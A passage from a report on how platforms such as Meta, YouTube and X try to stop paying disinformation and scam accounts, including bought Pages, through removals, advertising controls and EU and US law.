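In July 2025 YouTube reworded its rule on repetitious videos to make clear that channels cannot earn advertising money from mass-produced content. That month Meta announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reused other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose access to its payment programmes and reach fewer people. Meta's rule is better suited to Pages that repost viral videos than to Pages that generate their own pictures, because a new AI image is not a copy of someone else's photograph.

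Meta also bars payment for posts that its outside fact-checkers rate false, and it may cut off accounts that repeatedly publish them. *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026), by What to Fix, a non-profit that studies how platforms pay creators, tested how well this works. For the study, the Bosnian fact-checkers Raskrinkavanje identified 290 Facebook Pages that they had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. The researchers compared the dates of the false ratings with an archive of Meta's lists of paid partners.

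Fifty-one of the Pages had been in at least one payment programme. Meta had invited nine of them to its newest, invitation-only programme, including the Page that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked most often, 464 times. One account received 30 ratings of "false" before Meta paused its payments. The researchers found no consistent link between the number of ratings and whether Meta imposed a restriction.

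In *Banned but still paid*, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that 84% of the accounts that lost access to payments got it back. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, and some lasted two days. Despite the headline, the accounts had lost access to payments but had not necessarily been banned from Facebook.

The 84% is based on at most 51 accounts, the number that had ever been in a programme. The study covers only one fact-checking organisation's ratings, and Meta may have treated other countries differently. It does not show how much the Pages earned. Meta did not respond to the researchers' questions.

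This rule now rarely applies in the United States, because Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships there in January 2025. The user-written notes that replaced them carry no penalties.

Science Feedback found that, in a broader group of accounts in Europe, 22% of eligible low-credibility accounts on Facebook appeared to be earning money, compared with 51% of high-credibility ones. On YouTube the figures were 81% and 90%. Facebook's rules or its invitations therefore seem to exclude a larger share of unreliable publishers than YouTube's do. However, the researchers inferred who was being paid from public signs, and a low-credibility channel can follow YouTube's rules.

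According to What to Fix, Facebook pays only into a registered payout account tied to the name on the recipient's tax details, so someone who buys a Page has to register their own account or borrow somebody else's. It is less clear whether the Page itself stays eligible for payouts after a sale. On YouTube, advice for sellers suggests that a channel keeps its right to earn money after a sale.

If a platform stops payments to a channel but doesn't restrict the person running it, that person can buy another channel that still receives payments. What to Fix recommends that Meta restrict the person by blocking every payout account they manage and refusing new ones. This would make a bought Page less valuable to someone Meta has already caught, but it would not affect first-time buyers.

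X tried to reduce the incentive to pose as an American. In March 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that payments would give more weight to engagement from a user's home region. An account in Nigeria posting about American politics would have earned less from American readers, whatever name it used. Elon Musk said the same day that X would pause the plan for further consideration, according to Engadget's *X is changing its revenue-sharing policy* (2026).

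### Removing accounts and networks

Meta wrote of its own removals in August 2026 that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." As police and platforms put pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, similar operations appeared in other countries. The people behind Doppelganger split one large campaign into several smaller ones. Meta argues that removals still raise its opponents' costs.

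What an operator loses when a platform removes an account depends on how they got it. A buyer loses the purchase price, while an operator who creates Pages in batches loses very little with each one. Removing a whole network at once hurts batch creators more, because they also lose the Pages they could have used to promote replacements.

A journalist now at Indicator found 95 Facebook Pages with more than 7.7 million followers that regularly posted invented headlines. Indicator reports that Meta reviewed the Pages and removed 81, because fake accounts ran them or because they posed as American while posting about politics. The Vietnamese spam Pages that Lead Stories was still counting in November 2026 may belong to different people, but removing one set of Pages evidently did not stop others from operating.

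Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres and over 159 million scam adverts in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It is hard to tell from these totals whether enforcement succeeded or failed, because removals rise when operators replace the accounts they lose.

Arrests affect the people behind the accounts more directly. In an operation with the US Department of Justice, the Thai police and other companies, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts and other assets and shared information that contributed to 63 arrests. Arrests are harder to use against a company like BeeUp, whose chief executive talks to reporters and which may not be breaking the law where it operates.

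### Advertisers who pay without knowing

Lavigne and colleagues found that adverts from Canadian public bodies and companies were funding fabricated news. These advertisers did not have to choose the websites. An advertiser using an automated exchange typically chooses the kind of reader it wants and sets a price, and software places the advert on whichever participating website that reader opens. The website's owner receives part of the payment.

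An advertiser can respond by running adverts only on sites it has approved, but it will then reach fewer people or pay more. An advertising exchange can refuse the websites. That could work even if Facebook left every Page online, since a Page that sends readers to a site without adverts earns nothing from their visits. The operators would probably open new sites, but an advertising system would have to accept each one.

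The case for cutting off adverts is inferred from how the business works, since the Canadian researchers documented the funding but did not test what happens when it stops. Cutting off adverts would also not affect cryptocurrency scammers and political operators, because neither needs advertising income.

### What the law covers

Selling an account is not in itself illegal, so the law mostly applies to what happens before or after the sale. Hijacking an account usually involves unauthorised access to a computer system, and the giveaway livestreams are fraud no matter who owns the channel.

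Since October 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission has prohibited selling or buying followers that come from bots or hijacked accounts. The ban applies if the seller or buyer knew or should have known the followers were fake, and if the followers serve to misrepresent someone's influence for commercial purposes. It could cover a Page padded with bots before a sale, but it would not cover a Page whose real followers joined for recipes and now get investment tips.

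In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Platforms must also give priority to reports from "trusted flaggers" such as Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research centre. Debunk.org's reports in 2025 led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook Pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and impersonation of public authorities, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Debunk.org estimates that the Pages had run about 5.9 million adverts, an average of roughly 225 each.

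Other notices have had less effect. What to Fix spent more than a year alerting Meta to 11 accounts that seemed to belong to people or organisations under EU sanctions and appeared to have access to payments. It sent emails, reported the accounts on the platform and filed formal notices under the Act. On 20 July 2026, four of the 11 still showed signs of being able to earn money, according to What to Fix's *EU* (2026). TikTok and YouTube removed some similar accounts or payment features after researchers reported them. Euronews (2026) notes that the research did not establish whether anyone had received money.

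The Act also gives approved researchers a right to data from large platforms, which could settle many of the questions about who earns how much. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that its requests for payment data, submitted in January 2026, had gone unanswered. Large platforms including Meta have also signed an EU code of conduct that commits them to "demonetize disinformation". The code barely addresses accounts that change hands, and it may never apply to an operator who posts celebrity gossip or pictures of cabins.

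### The case against strict rules

A ban on selling or renaming accounts would affect many people who deceive nobody. A café's new owner will usually want its Page, with the reviews and regular customers. A charity may rename its account after a merger, and a person may do so after marrying or changing gender. Asking owners to tell followers about a change of name or control would burden these people much less than a ban.

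Mistakes would also be common at the scale on which platforms work. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. That is a share of everything people produced, not of what Meta removed, so for 200 billion items it would allow almost 200 million wrongful removals.

Showing administrators' locations carries a different risk. It may endanger someone who runs a Page critical of a government, and it may make an exile look like a foreign impostor to readers at home. X lets users show a region instead of a country, which Bier presented as protection for people in places with limited freedom of speech. It also exempts government accounts, to protect leaders from terrorism, according to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*. Showing a large region can hide which country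 a critic is in, but it also helps scammers who falsely claim to be from a neighboring country.

Location labels can also invite abuse. Earlier studies cited by Chuai and colleagues found more regionally discriminatory replies on the Chinese platform Weibo after it began showing users' locations, though experiments on three Chinese platforms found less cyberbullying. On X, replies pointing out a mismatch became more common but stayed rare. The researchers recommend treating a mismatch as a reason to look more closely, not as a reason to punish, and letting users contest a wrong location.
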